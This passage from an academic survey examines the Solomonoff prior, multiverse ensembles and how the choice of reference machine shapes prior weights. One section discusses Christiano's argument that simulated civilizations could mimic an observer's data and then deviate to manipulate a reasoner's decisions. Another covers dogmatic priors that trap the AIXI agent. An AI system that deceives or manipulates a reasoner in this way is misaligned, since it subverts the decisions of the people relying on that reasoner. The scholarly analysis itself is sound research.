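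It is unclear whether Hutter's estimates contradict them. He needs only about 111 bits to pick out one human being, while even a tenth of 20,000 bytes is 16,000 bits. But those 111 bits only locate the person and don't include the translation, and neither he nor Kosoy and Appel give a figure for the rest of the bridge.

Kosoy and Appel themselves consider another reply, that the extra bits may be easy to learn. By Sterkenburg's bound, a bridge of 1,000 bits adds at most 1,000 bits to a forecaster's total excess loss, however long the data run, and a single image from an ordinary camera contains far more than 1,000 bits of data. The toy world, for example, has 65,536 addresses. If its rule produces cells that look random, each reading eliminates about half of the remaining wrong addresses, so few are left after about 16 readings.

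Kosoy and Appel answer that learning can be much slower for a reasoner that has to act. A forecaster finds out the right answer after every forecast, but someone guessing an $n$-bit password learns from each failure only that one password is wrong. They may need $2^n$ attempts, which is about a million for 20 bits. Kosoy and Appel also mention Thompson sampling, in which the reasoner repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. In one guarantee for this method, the time needed to reach a given level of performance grows with the square of the prior's entropy, so doubling the uncertainty in bits quadruples the time.

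The password is an extreme case, since only the correct guess gives any information about it. Most wrong bridges are easier to detect because they give wrong readings almost all the time. The hypotheses that survive this early elimination give Kosoy and Appel a better argument than the password does. These hypotheses agree about nearly all the data, so evidence that could separate them arrives slowly. If one differs from the others only in a rare situation, the prior largely determines what the reasoner expects when that situation first occurs.

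### Simulators with a cheaper bridge

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings could deliberately create such hypotheses, and that these might dominate the Solomonoff prior. His argument depends on the following premises.

1. It takes many bits to describe the data from a real camera. A program has to simulate our world, find the camera in it and translate the camera's physical state into data.
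2. Some very short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent life evolves and spreads. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could do this.
3. Some of the inhabitants discover how short their world's program is. They realize that people elsewhere may use a universal prior to make important decisions, and that their own world contributes to its forecasts. Some of them want to influence those decisions. If they try with a probability of 1 in 1,000, this adds only about 10 bits to the description.
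4. A short bridge reads data from some part of their world that they can control. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives examples from the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. The bridge might read one cell at regular intervals, or check whether a certain pattern is present in a certain region.
5. The inhabitants work out what data a reasoner elsewhere is likely to receive and reproduce them in that part of their world. Their program keeps its weight as long as the data match. At a moment that suits them, they produce something else.
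6. Their world, their bridge and the choice of whom to imitate together take fewer bits than our world and the bridge to our camera.

If the difference in the last premise is d bits, the simulators' program has $2^d$ times the weight of the honest one. Evidence can't correct this before the deception, because both programs predict the same data until then. Sterkenburg's bound also gives little protection, since a single false forecast may lead to an irreversible decision.

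Christiano thinks that programs controlled by such civilizations could plausibly start with a combined weight of more than one in a million or one in a billion, equivalent to 20 or 30 bits. That is far less than the 111 bits Hutter needs to find one person. However, the simulators must also choose which data to imitate, and specifying that choice takes more bits. Christiano expects them to concentrate on data behind important decisions, which leaves far fewer targets than there are places in our universe. The argument depends on this saving enough bits, a claim he supports with informal comparisons rather than a calculation.

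Michael Cohen objects that the inhabitants can't know which part of their world the bridge reads. In the discussion under his *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, he considers a Turing machine that computes a world on its work tapes and writes data on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the world, so the inhabitants can't observe it. In his example, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which can write 0, write 1 or do nothing. This leaves $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which no amount of intelligence can reduce. Cohen concludes that sensible inhabitants wouldn't spend resources on such a gamble.

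Christiano accepts that the inhabitants can't know the output rule. But none of those $3^{80}$ rules would print the data from a camera either, because the machine would need many more states to find and read the camera. He therefore compares two small fractions of all longer output rules, the share that read a particular camera and the share that read something the inhabitants can control. The inhabitants can try many things at once, such as arranging matter in star-sized clumps, running experiments at unprecedented energies or building a quadrillion cameras. He concedes that a camera on Earth has an advantage because it comes earlier in history, in a world with fewer interesting structures to compete with it, but he considers this advantage small.

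This answers Cohen's point about entropy, since the simulators needn't guess the exact rule if the rules they can influence are together more probable than the honest one. Cohen's doubts about their motives are harder to dismiss. Christiano suggests that a civilization could pursue the plan with a probability of 1 percent, which would carry a penalty of only 7 bits. Cohen replies that caring about something a little doesn't mean occasionally acting as if nothing else mattered. But the simulators wouldn't need to randomize if the plan were worth the small share of their resources it required, as Christiano thinks it would be.

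*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a further objection: understanding the prior well enough to control it must take the simulators less computing power than using it would. They live inside one of the programs that the prior covers, so they have to predict a calculation that includes their own world. A commenter replies that such gaps in computing power are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. That makes a gap possible here, but it doesn't establish that one exists.

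A prior over worlds is still subject to the argument if it penalizes bridges by their length in bits. The simulators' world could have more complicated laws than ours and still get more weight, if its bridge were short enough. Kosoy and Appel therefore try to remove the advantage of a short bridge by dropping the penalty for bridges altogether.

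## Ensembles of all computable or all mathematical worlds

So far we have assumed that at most one of the rival world hypotheses describes a real world. Some theorists suggest that they all do. The physicist John Wheeler asked why these particular equations, and not others, govern the world. That question would not arise if every set of equations governed some world. Observers would then have to work out which world they are in, rather than which world exists.

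This changes the meaning of the weight P(w), but we still need it. Among all computable histories, every finite record continues in every possible way, so their existence gives us no reason to expect one continuation over another. As *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) points out, if a computer ran every program, we would still have to distinguish our universe from the rest. *And the math will set you free* (2015) argues that if we are Turing machines, we could live in any universe that can run such machines, so we can predict only that ours is complex enough to simulate intelligences like us. To predict anything more, we need a measure over the worlds.

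### Running every program at once

*A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) considers universes in which time passes in discrete steps and a finite string of bits describes each state. A program prints these states one after another, with commas between them. Each program is a string of the symbols 0, 1 and the comma, so we can list programs by length and then alphabetically: the empty program, 0, 1, the comma, 00, 01 and so on.

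Schmidhuber interleaves the programs, because if they ran in turn, the first one that never stops would keep the later ones from running. Program 1 executes an instruction at every second step, program 2 at every second of the remaining steps, program 3 at every second of the steps still left, and so on. The first 16 steps are as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
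|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Which of its instructions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 1 |

Program k executes its nth instruction at step $2^{k-1}(2n-1)$, so every instruction of every program eventually runs. The inhabitants of these universes don't notice the delays between instructions, because their time consists only of the printed states.

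If we weight each universe by its share of the computer's time, the weights depend on the schedule. Here, program k gets a share of $2^{-k}$. There are 121 programs with four symbols or fewer, so a program with five symbols gets at most $2^{-122}$. We could instead run one step of every program started so far, start one more, and repeat. This would compute the same universes, but in the long run all the programs would get equal time.

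Schmidhuber instead applies Solomonoff's weights to whole histories. His programs use three symbols, so each extra symbol divides a program's weight by three. He counts only programs that print the history and then halt.

These weights make a large difference because most histories have no pattern. Fewer than one in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ histories of a given length has a program more than ten symbols shorter than itself. If all histories of that length had equal weight, we should expect pure noise from now on, however regular the past had been. Under Schmidhuber's weights, a regular past is good evidence of a short program, and Schmidhuber concludes that our universe probably has one and will remain partly predictable. This conclusion comes entirely from the weights, so someone who believed in only one world and gave the same weights to rival hypotheses about it would reach the same conclusion.

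### Machines that can revise their output

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber considers machines that can change a symbol after printing it, which the machines used so far can't do. He calls a world describable if some finite program prints it and revises each bit only finitely many times. The program doesn't have to indicate when a bit has become final.

An example is the number Ω, the probability that a given universal machine halts if its program comes from coin tosses. We can approximate Ω by interleaving all programs and adding $2^{-n}$ to a running total whenever a program of n bits halts. Each digit eventually settles, but no algorithm can determine when. If the digits of Ω determined where errors occur in some world, the errors would look just like coin tosses to its inhabitants. Schmidhuber concedes that they might have no way of discovering the pattern.

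| Machine | Permitted revisions | Program for the first n digits of Ω | Prior from random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | None | About n bits | Can be approximated from below |
| Enumerable output | Only those that make the output larger, read as a binary fraction | Grows like log n | Can be approximated, but not always from below |
| General | Any | Grows like log n | Cannot be approximated |

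The running total for Ω never falls, so an enumerable output machine can print it. This machine gives a history containing n digits of Ω more weight than a monotone machine does, by a factor that grows without bound as n increases. Some strings have short programs on a general machine but not on an enumerable output machine, so a prior based on general machines favors still more worlds.

But a serious drawback of general machines is that some of their programs keep changing the same bit forever and so describe no world. No machine can identify these programs, even if it may revise its verdict finitely many times before settling on the right one. If such a machine existed, we could write a program that runs it on the program's own code. The program would keep changing one output bit while the current verdict was "settles" and stop while it was "doesn't settle", so either final verdict would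 be false.

We might hope to mix all the priors that a machine can approximate into one prior of the same type, as Solomonoff's mixture does for a smaller class. The mixture P would have to be universal, meaning that for every prior Q in the class, P is at least some positive constant times Q. Hutter proved that no such P exists. His main idea is to divide the worlds into blocks, with at least 2n worlds in the nth block, and find the world in each block to which P gives the least weight. Let Q give that world n times as much weight as P does, and give the rest of the block nothing. The total weight of each block is then at most half as large under Q as under P, so Q is a legitimate prior. But Q exceeds P by a factor of n in the nth block, and no constant covers every n. (The full proof also deals with the fact that we only have approximations of P.)

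So there is no largest ensemble with a prior we could approximate. Enumerable output machines have a universal prior, but it only partly justifies Occam's razor. A short program can copy its random input to its output forever. If that program takes 10 bits, the histories it prints have a total weight of 1/1,024, although nearly every one of them has weight zero. We would therefore have a fixed chance of living in some endlessly complex world. Schmidhuber prefers a prior that also penalizes long computations.

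### All mathematical structures

Tegmark, in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1998), proposes a larger ensemble, in which everything that exists mathematically also exists physically. He uses David Hilbert's criterion that something exists mathematically if it is free from contradiction. The theory has no adjustable constants, and Tegmark uses it to predict that our world is the most "generic" structure consistent with our observations. Three-dimensional space isn't generic, since mathematics allows any number of dimensions, but he argues that this doesn't refute the theory, because higher dimensions would rule out stable atoms and thus observers. He acknowledges that "generic" has no exact meaning without a measure.

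Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, adds an argument from the premise that a reality exists independently of humans. A complete description of this reality would have to make sense to aliens or computers that don't share our concepts, so words like "particle" could only be labels. Without their meanings, only abstract entities and the relations between them remain, which is what a mathematical structure is. He concludes that the world is such a structure. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) accepts the premise but concludes only that the world instantiates a structure, as three apples instantiate the number three without being a number. It also notes that to get from our world to all the others, Tegmark needs a further premise, the Platonist claim that all mathematical structures exist. We can use structures as hypotheses without accepting either step, but we then have to specify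 which structures to include.

A prior over all mathematical structures is hard to define because ordinary probability theory distributes weight over a set, and there are too many structures to form a set, even if we count isomorphic ones only once. Tegmark counts a set of elements with no relations as a structure, so there is at least one structure for every size of set, including every infinite size. Suppose we had a set containing one example of each size. We could combine all their elements into a single set, and by Cantor's theorem the set of all its subsets would be larger than any of the examples, so no such set of examples exists. We could choose a countable list of structures and give all others zero weight, but then the prior would depend only on our list.

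*On Conway's Numbers and Games, the Von Neumann Universe* (2025) raises a related difficulty by distinguishing two versions of Tegmark's hypothesis. In one, reality is the von Neumann universe, a hierarchy of sets in which each new level contains all the subsets of the previous one. In the other, reality consists of the objects and morphisms (maps between objects) of all categories. Tegmark instead imagines a telephone book that gives every structure a natural number. The von Neumann hierarchy contains uncountably many sets, so no such book could list them all.

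Tegmark later suggested a restriction that makes the telephone book possible. Under his computable universe hypothesis, every relation in a structure is defined by a program that is guaranteed to halt. A test for whether a number is prime always halts, but nobody knows whether a search for twin primes (primes that differ by 2) above n halts for every n. Schmidhuber's universes have to unfold step by step, whereas Tegmark only requires programs that compute the relations. Each computable structure has a finite description, so there are only countably many. The collection of all of them has infinitely many defining relations, so it isn't a computable structure itself, which avoids the paradox of a collection that contains itself.

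However, the restriction also excludes virtually every successful theory in physics, as Tegmark admits. These theories use real numbers, which generally take infinitely many bits to specify, and a program that compares two equal real numbers digit by digit never finishes. He considers replacing them with algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Programs can compare these exactly, but integrating an algebraic function can give a function that isn't algebraic, and physicists need integration to solve their equations. He also notes that no measurement has gone beyond about 15 significant digits, so the continuum could be an approximation to something discrete.

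### Whether the whole is simpler than its parts

Schmidhuber and Tegmark both argue that an ensemble can be simpler than its members. According to Schmidhuber, all universes together take less information to specify than just one. A program that prints a typical integer n needs about $\log_2 n$ bits, while a very short program can print all the integers. Similarly, Einstein's field equations are short, but specifying a typical solution requires a vast amount of initial data.

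This holds only for typical members. The toy world in which every cell dies at once is simpler than a program that runs all programs. The saving is large only for worlds that contain a lot of information.

Even then, the saving disappears when we try to explain an observer's data. The law and start of one toy world take 14 bits, and the observer's address in it takes 16. If we run all 16,384 toy worlds, we no longer need the 14 bits for the law and start, but the address needs 14 more to identify the observer's world. Apart from a fixed number of bits for the loop, the total is 30 in both cases. In the formula, a factor of $2^{-14}$ moves from P(w) to P(a | w), and the forecasts stay the same. Hutter gets the same result for a multiverse of all computable universes.

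A still simpler ensemble contains every possible way of filling the toy world's 65,536 cell states. With equal weights, it gives each record of 100 readings a probability of $2^{-100}$, the same as any sequence of 100 fair coin tosses. So the simplest description of what exists can be useless for prediction.

Tegmark acknowledges that the bits saved by describing the whole ensemble are needed again to specify which structure we inhabit. He compares the equations of physics to a telephone number for that structure, and he thinks those bits describe our location rather than reality as a whole. This reply is reasonable if we want the simplest account of what exists, but it gives no reason to change a prior, because an observer's forecasts depend on both the world and the observer's location.

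Tegmark also draws the stronger conclusion that if a complete description of our observable universe takes $10^{100}$ bits, then either the underlying structure takes at least that many bits or we live in a multiverse. This leaves out a short law with chance outcomes. Tegmark excludes chance because a mathematical structure is timeless and nothing in it can happen at random, and he says that a convincing demonstration of true randomness would refute his hypothesis. It is hard to see what such a demonstration could be, because an outcome with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to record if it happened by chance, and the same number to locate if all outcomes exist, weighted by their probabilities.

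### No way to count all worlds equally

Schmidhuber quotes Tegmark as writing that "all mathematical structures are a priori given equal statistical weight". Equal weights are impossible for an infinite list of worlds, as they are for any infinite list of hypotheses. If we instead give equal weights to the first N worlds and let N grow, the result depends on the order of the list. For example, half the whole numbers are odd when listed as 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., but two thirds are odd when listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, .... Reordering the worlds can likewise give any proportion of lawful to lawless ones, as long as there are infinitely many of both.

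Uncountable ensembles can have a uniform measure, such as the one that fair coin tosses define on infinite strings of bits. Under this measure, each new bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before, so an observer could never learn anything about later bits from earlier ones.

Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable on a countable list of worlds. Fewer than 1,000 worlds can have a weight above 1/1,000, and only finitely many descriptions are shorter than any given length, so all sufficiently long descriptions must get small weights. This does not determine how quickly the weights should fall or in which language to measure length.

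We also have to decide whether to count tables that differ only in their labels as one structure or separately. Consider a structure with two elements and one operation that combines any two elements into one. There are $2^4 = 16$ tables for such an operation. The group with two elements (addition in which 1 + 1 = 0) has two of these tables, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 gives a different one. The operation that always returns the first element has only one, because swapping the labels leaves its table unchanged. The group therefore gets twice the weight of the second structure if we count tables, but the same weight if we count structures.

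A structure with n elements has n!/s tables, where s is the number of its symmetries, the relabelings that leave all its relations unchanged. This number includes the trivial relabeling, which leaves every label in place. With ten elements, a structure with only the trivial symmetry has 3,628,800 tables, while a completely symmetric one has a single table. Counting tables therefore gives symmetric structures less weight than counting each structure once. Even if we count each structure once, almost all large finite graphs have only the trivial symmetry. Tegmark suggests that the symmetry of our physical laws is unsurprising because symmetry is more the rule than the exception among mathematical structures. His suggestion needs a measure that favors symmetric structures, for example because they have shorter descriptions.

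Tegmark notes two further complications. First, any two structures can be combined, without adding relations between them, into a third. Inhabitants of the original two would notice no difference, so every inhabited world recurs in infinitely many combinations. Second, duplicate descriptions of computable structures are as hard to detect as duplicate programs, although an algorithm can find duplicates among finite structures. He thinks both complications could matter only through the choice of measure.

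In reply to critics who say that his theory allows anything, Tegmark points out that we can imagine many things that correspond to no mathematical structure. If we remove the meanings of the words from "God created Adam and Eve", all that remains is a set of three elements with a relation between the first and each of the other two. He also doubts that there are structures in which miracles are common but there is still enough regularity for observers to evolve. To the objection that his theory lacks a measure, he replies that cosmologists haven't found one for ordinary inflationary universes either, so the lack can hardly be a decisive objection to his theory alone. This may be a fair defense, but it doesn't provide the probabilities he needs. His doubt about miracles also depends on a measure, because "common" presupposes one.

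His own tentative proposal is to encode structures as strings of bits and give a string of n bits the weight $2^{-n}$. He calls it a major concern that the weights then depend on the encoding, and he sees no obvious encoding to choose. In one code he uses for illustration, the strings for the group with two elements (11220000110) and Boolean algebra (11220001110) are equally long, but a code with a special symbol for groups could make the first much shorter.

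## How the choice of language changes the weights

Tegmark's special symbol for groups illustrates that the length of any description depends on the language it is written in, and someone has to choose that language. For the Solomonoff prior, the language is the reference machine. The usual reply to this problem is a theorem that limits how much the choice can matter.

### The invariance theorem

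Let $K_U(x)$ and $K_V(x)$ be the lengths of the shortest programs for x on two universal machines, U and V. The invariance theorem states that there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \leq c$$

This holds because U can imitate V. Some string t, called a translator, makes U treat whatever follows it as a program for V. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then t followed by p makes U print x, so $K_U(x)$ is at most $K_V(x)$ plus the length of t. V also has a translator for U's programs, which gives the corresponding inequality with U and V swapped. The constant c is the length of the longer translator. Switching machines therefore multiplies or divides a weight of the form $2^{-K}$ by at most $2^c$.

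The constant c in the theorem need not be small. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, takes a string s of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine gives s a probability of about $2^{-1,000,000}$. He defines a bad machine that prints s if its program is the single bit 0, and that runs whatever follows a 1 as an ordinary program. The bad machine is universal and gives s a probability of at least 1/2.

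### Two languages for the toy world

Much less contrived languages can also disagree. So far, we have written each law of the toy world as a table of eight outputs, which takes 8 bits. We could instead write a formula that gives a cell's next state from its current state and those of its left and right neighbors. Suppose one language builds these formulas from AND, OR and NOT, and another builds them from AND, the constant 1 and XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Both languages can express all 256 laws. Each has six symbols, including three for the cells, so 3 bits per symbol are enough.

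| A cell becomes live if | Table | AND, OR, NOT | AND, XOR, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one neighbor was live | 8 bits | 9 bits | 21 bits |
| exactly one neighbor was live | 8 bits | 24 bits | 9 bits |

Without XOR, the "exactly one" law becomes "left or right, and not both", which takes eight symbols instead of three. Without OR, the "at least one" law takes seven symbols. The language with OR therefore gives the "at least one" law $2^{15}$, or 32,768, times as much weight as the "exactly one" law. The language with XOR gives the "exactly one" law $2^{12}$, or 4,096, times as much weight as the "at least one" law, and the table gives the two laws equal weight.

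If both languages allowed definitions, we could define the missing operation once and reuse it. That definition would be the translator, and its length would hardly matter for formulas with thousands of symbols. But these laws are at most as long as the definition, so the constant determines which law ranks first. *LT^2C^2* (2013) makes the same point about short bit sequences, noting that for any sequence, some machine makes it as simple as possible.

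Observation can still settle this particular dispute. At the second step, the starting cell comes back to life under the "at least one" law and stays dead under the other. Anyone who records that cell at that time learns which law is right, whatever language they use.

### Differences that no record can settle

The same thing happens with any hypotheses that predict different observations. If a language favors one of them by c bits, the other catches up once it has assigned the data $2^c$ times as much probability. A growing record of observations can therefore outweigh any constant, which is why specialists in prediction often consider the choice of machine harmless.

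But the argument requires the hypotheses to disagree about the record, and hypotheses about different worlds can agree on it. Suppose an observer in the toy world records cell 12 until the world ends at step 1,024. The cell on the opposite side of the ring is 32 cells away, and effects spread by at most one cell per step. If that cell breaks the law during the last 30 steps, the effect can't reach the observer in time. Every reading is then the same in the lawful world and the exceptional one, so their relative weight never changes.

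In our original code, specifying the cell and the step at which the exception begins takes 16 bits, so the exception looks improbable. But we can copy Müller's trick and let the program 0 stand for the exceptional world, putting a 1 in front of every other program. The lawful world then takes 15 bits and the exceptional one takes 1 bit, so the exceptional world has 16,384 times as much weight, and no observation will change that ratio. The same is true in our own universe of regions so distant that their light will never reach us.

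Worlds can also differ in how many copies of the observer they contain. A record has the same probability in a world with one toy ring as in a world with two identical, unconnected rings, as long as the weights of the places in each world add up to one. The two-ring world therefore gets less weight only by an amount that depends on how briefly the language can express "twice".

The code for addresses has a similar effect within a single world. Both laws in the table treat left and right alike, so two cells at equal distances on either side of the starting cell have identical histories. If the code makes addresses on the right 2 bits shorter, an observer who could be in either cell must forever consider the right one four times as likely.

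### Choosing a machine is choosing the weights

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, compare the priors that come from feeding coin tosses to a universal machine with the mixtures that give a positive weight to every hypothesis in Solomonoff's class. The two kinds of prior were already known to agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues prove that the two sets are identical (setting aside the probability of the empty string), provided an algorithm can approximate the weights from below. Choosing the machine's language therefore leaves as much freedom as choosing these weights.

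Their proof turns any such list of weights into a machine. For example, to give a favorite hypothesis a weight of 3/4, we write 3/4 as 1/2 + 1/4 and reserve the code words 0 and 10 for that hypothesis. All other hypotheses get code words that begin with 11. This machine is universal, and its prior contains exactly the weights we wanted. So requiring the prior to come from a universal machine rules out very few opinions about which hypotheses are probable.

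Wood and colleagues also consider all priors in the class that dominate the others. One prior dominates another if it gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The convergence proofs need only dominance, but there are more dominant priors than those that universal machines produce. A universal machine's prior always leaves some chance that the data stop after n bits, because some program runs another program until it has printed n bits and then halts. If we alter a dominant prior so that the data never stop before the first bit, it still dominates, but no universal machine produces it. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the priors that come from machines have any advantage for induction.

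Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice of language. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that this gives the same class of priors. The average still depends on how the machines are weighted, and those weights need as much justification as the original choice.

### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to derive the weights of machines from the machines themselves. His bad machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading one extra bit, while the ordinary machine has to read the whole million-bit string to imitate the bad one. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, we could find the weights with a random walk from machine to machine. We would start with any universal machine and feed it random bits. After each bit, we would move to the machine whose behavior it now imitates, avoiding moves to machines that aren't universal. A machine's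 natural weight would be the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run.

The method fails because there are no such long-run shares. Müller constructs a sequence of universal machines in which the ith machine leads to the next one with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$. The product of all these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches the first machine has at least a 28 percent chance of never coming back. As the walk continues, the probability of finding it at any given machine tends to zero.

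Müller then gives a more general reason for the failure. Suppose we take every machine and rename its outputs, using a rule that an algorithm can carry out and reverse. The renamed machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did. A method based only on imitation must therefore give a string the same probability as every string it could be renamed to. There are infinitely many of these, so each would get probability zero. Smaller collections of machines can have stable shares, but renaming the outputs of such a collection produces another collection that works equally well.

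Renaming strings corresponds physically to changing the format used to describe a system. For example, we could describe the state of a gas as a string of bits by writing the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and an algorithm can convert one format into the other. Nothing in the gas makes either format the correct one. Müller concludes that all attempts to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems establish this for his own method, and the renaming argument extends it to methods that treat all formats alike. However, a theorist could still give a reason to prefer some formats.

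### An agent that never finds out

The choice of machine can do more harm when a reasoner has to act. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which weights all computable environments by a universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Leike and Hutter take an ordinary universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of zero forever. For a small number ε, they then combine the two into

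$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This "dogmatic prior" is still universal, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight. With ε = 0.01, the agent gives ν a probability of about 99 percent and ξ about 1 percent. If it deviates from π, its expected reward is at most 0.0099, even if the reward under ξ is the maximum possible. The agent therefore follows π if its expected reward for doing so under ξ is more than 0.01. While it follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so their probabilities don't change and the agent has no reason to deviate later.

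The agent learns to predict what happens under its own policy, but it never learns what other actions would lead to. Those outcomes play the same role here as the far side of the ring. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and a dogmatic prior keeps it on a policy that gets every third bit right, while guessing by coin toss would get half of them right.

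The result doesn't apply to an agent that maximizes only its next reward. Later punishment doesn't affect its choices, so it still learns to predict. Researchers can also add a rule that forces the agent to explore, but Leike and Hutter point out that one such agent, BayesExp, must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the standard defenses of the Solomonoff prior undermine each other. After a long run of zeros, we expect another zero, but on a "gruesome" machine the program for zeros followed by ones is shorter than the program for zeros alone. Defenders answer that the predictions of any two Solomonoff priors almost surely converge as the data grow. This follows from the invariance theorem, since each prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the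 probability the other gives it. Defenders respond to the separate objection that these priors are uncomputable by saying that algorithms can approximate them, for example by limiting how long they search for short programs.

Neth objects that convergence need not hold under the approximation. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. To construct one, we compute the prior's forecast for each bit given the bits before it, then write down the less likely bit (or a 0 if both are equally likely). The prior gives each bit we write a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero.

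Different approximations can exclude different sequences. Suppose one reasoner always expects fair coin tosses, while another gives half its weight to coin tosses and half to an endless run of zeros. If the data are all zeros, the second reasoner becomes practically certain that the zeros will never stop. The first still gives this a probability of zero, so after seeing the same evidence they disagree almost as much as possible.

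We could accept only approximations that exclude the same sequences. Neth replies that this would assume more about the world than that it is computable, and the Solomonoff prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. A referee suggested that a reasoner's real probabilities could be the uncomputable ones, with the approximations only reporting them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if it were possible, but doubts that a physical reasoner can hold a prior that it could never represent or act on.

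*Realism about the external world* (2026) offers another defense: count as predictions of the theory only what holds for every universal machine. For instance, every machine's prior eventually expects a 1 after a long enough run of 1s. This defense is consistent, but it doesn't determine how much weight an unseen region deserves, because the machines disagree about that however much data we have. Neth's convergence theorem doesn't determine the weights of worlds either, even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, because it covers only events in the data stream.

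### Whether the prior justifies Occam's razor

Some theorists hope that the Solomonoff prior justifies Occam's razor as well as using it. The argument that Sterkenburg criticizes has roughly these steps.

1. The prior gives more probability to data with shorter descriptions.
2. Description length on a universal machine is an objective measure of simplicity, because of the invariance theorem.
3. The prior leads to successful predictions whenever a computable process generates the data.
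4. So a preference for simplicity leads to successful predictions, and researchers should build it into their methods.

Sterkenburg accepts that we can describe the prior in terms of short programs, but he points out that we get the same class of priors from mixtures with computable weights, or by feeding machines random bits from a suitable source other than fair coins. Program length has no special role in these descriptions. For any predictor, there is also a language in which simpler strings are more probable, because every probability distribution corresponds to some code in which probable strings are short. This holds even if coin tosses are the most natural source of random bits, as a defender could say.

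The claim that complexity is objective depends on whether we choose the machines or the string first. If we fix two machines and then let a string grow, its complexities per bit on the two machines converge. But for a string that is already fixed, we can choose two machines on which its complexities differ by as much as we like. The second case applies to a prior over worlds, because we want to know how much weight a particular world should get.

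The prior succeeds because of dominance, meaning that it gives every hypothesis in the class some positive weight. It would still succeed in the long run if complicated hypotheses started with most of the weight. Some simplicity bias is unavoidable on an infinite list, and the prior loses fewer bits before it learns a short program. But every choice of weights speeds up learning for the hypotheses it favors, so recommending short programs requires a reason to think that the true hypothesis is among them.

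The remaining advice is to treat the prior as an ideal to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method approximates the prior of some universal machine, so the advice rules out no computable method. The approximation also loses the guarantee of success that made the prior attractive. He recommends that researchers consider which assumptions their methods rely on and where those assumptions are appropriate. His case seems strong to me even for streams of data, and stronger for worlds, where the guarantee doesn't cover most of a hypothesis's content.

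### The smallest machine

One proposed remedy is to choose the smallest universal machine, which leaves little room to hide a favorite hypothesis. However, size can be measured in more than one way. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) lists one machine with 22 states and 2 symbols and another with 10 states and 3 symbols. The first has fewer symbols, but the second has fewer states and a smaller table of instructions. Even a fixed measure of size can leave ties, because swapping the symbols 0 and 1 throughout a machine gives another machine of the same size with different short outputs.

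Rathmanner and Hutter observe that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a code for the machines it imitates, and they think it is easier to argue that a code is natural than that a universal machine is. This may make the choice easier to discuss, but Müller's renaming argument also applies to codes.

We could also allow only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Their example suggests that the requirement wouldn't exclude much either. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 bits to imitate the ordinary one. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the policy, and "always do nothing" is a short description.

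*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a minimal machine as a Schelling point, a choice that people can settle on because it stands out. Each reasoner's background knowledge goes into a separate store that programs can read. This keeps the constants small and makes different people's results comparable. But people can agree on a machine without evidence that its short programs describe likely worlds.

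### A language drawn from physics

Physicists judge theories by how simple they look in terms of fields, particles and symmetries, so we could build the language from those concepts. This gives a reason to prefer some formats over others, which Müller's method lacked. The inhabitants of a toy world with the "exactly one" law would probably adopt XOR for the same reason.

We learned these concepts from observations, so if we put them into the prior and then update on the same observations, we count the evidence twice. We can avoid this by treating the new weights as the result of past learning, but then we need an earlier prior that led to them. Physics also has more than one vocabulary, since physicists can describe electromagnetism with fields or with potentials. And successful predictions in the regions we observe don't show that the same vocabulary is the right one for regions we can't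 observe.

A language taken from physics needn't limit us to the physics of its day, as Soares worried it would. If the language is universal, it can express every computable successor theory, and a successor that predicts the data better will eventually overcome the penalty for the translator's length. A bias toward familiar concepts remains wherever the data don't favor one theory over another.

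### Treating the choice as subjective

Subjective Bayesians hold that a prior expresses a person's own assumptions, so they don't expect a theorem to select one. Neth quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who wasn't distressed that honest people might still disagree even if they communicate freely. On this view, the language is one more assumption to state openly. The drawback is that two people can share all their evidence, make no mistakes and still disagree forever about what lies beyond that evidence.

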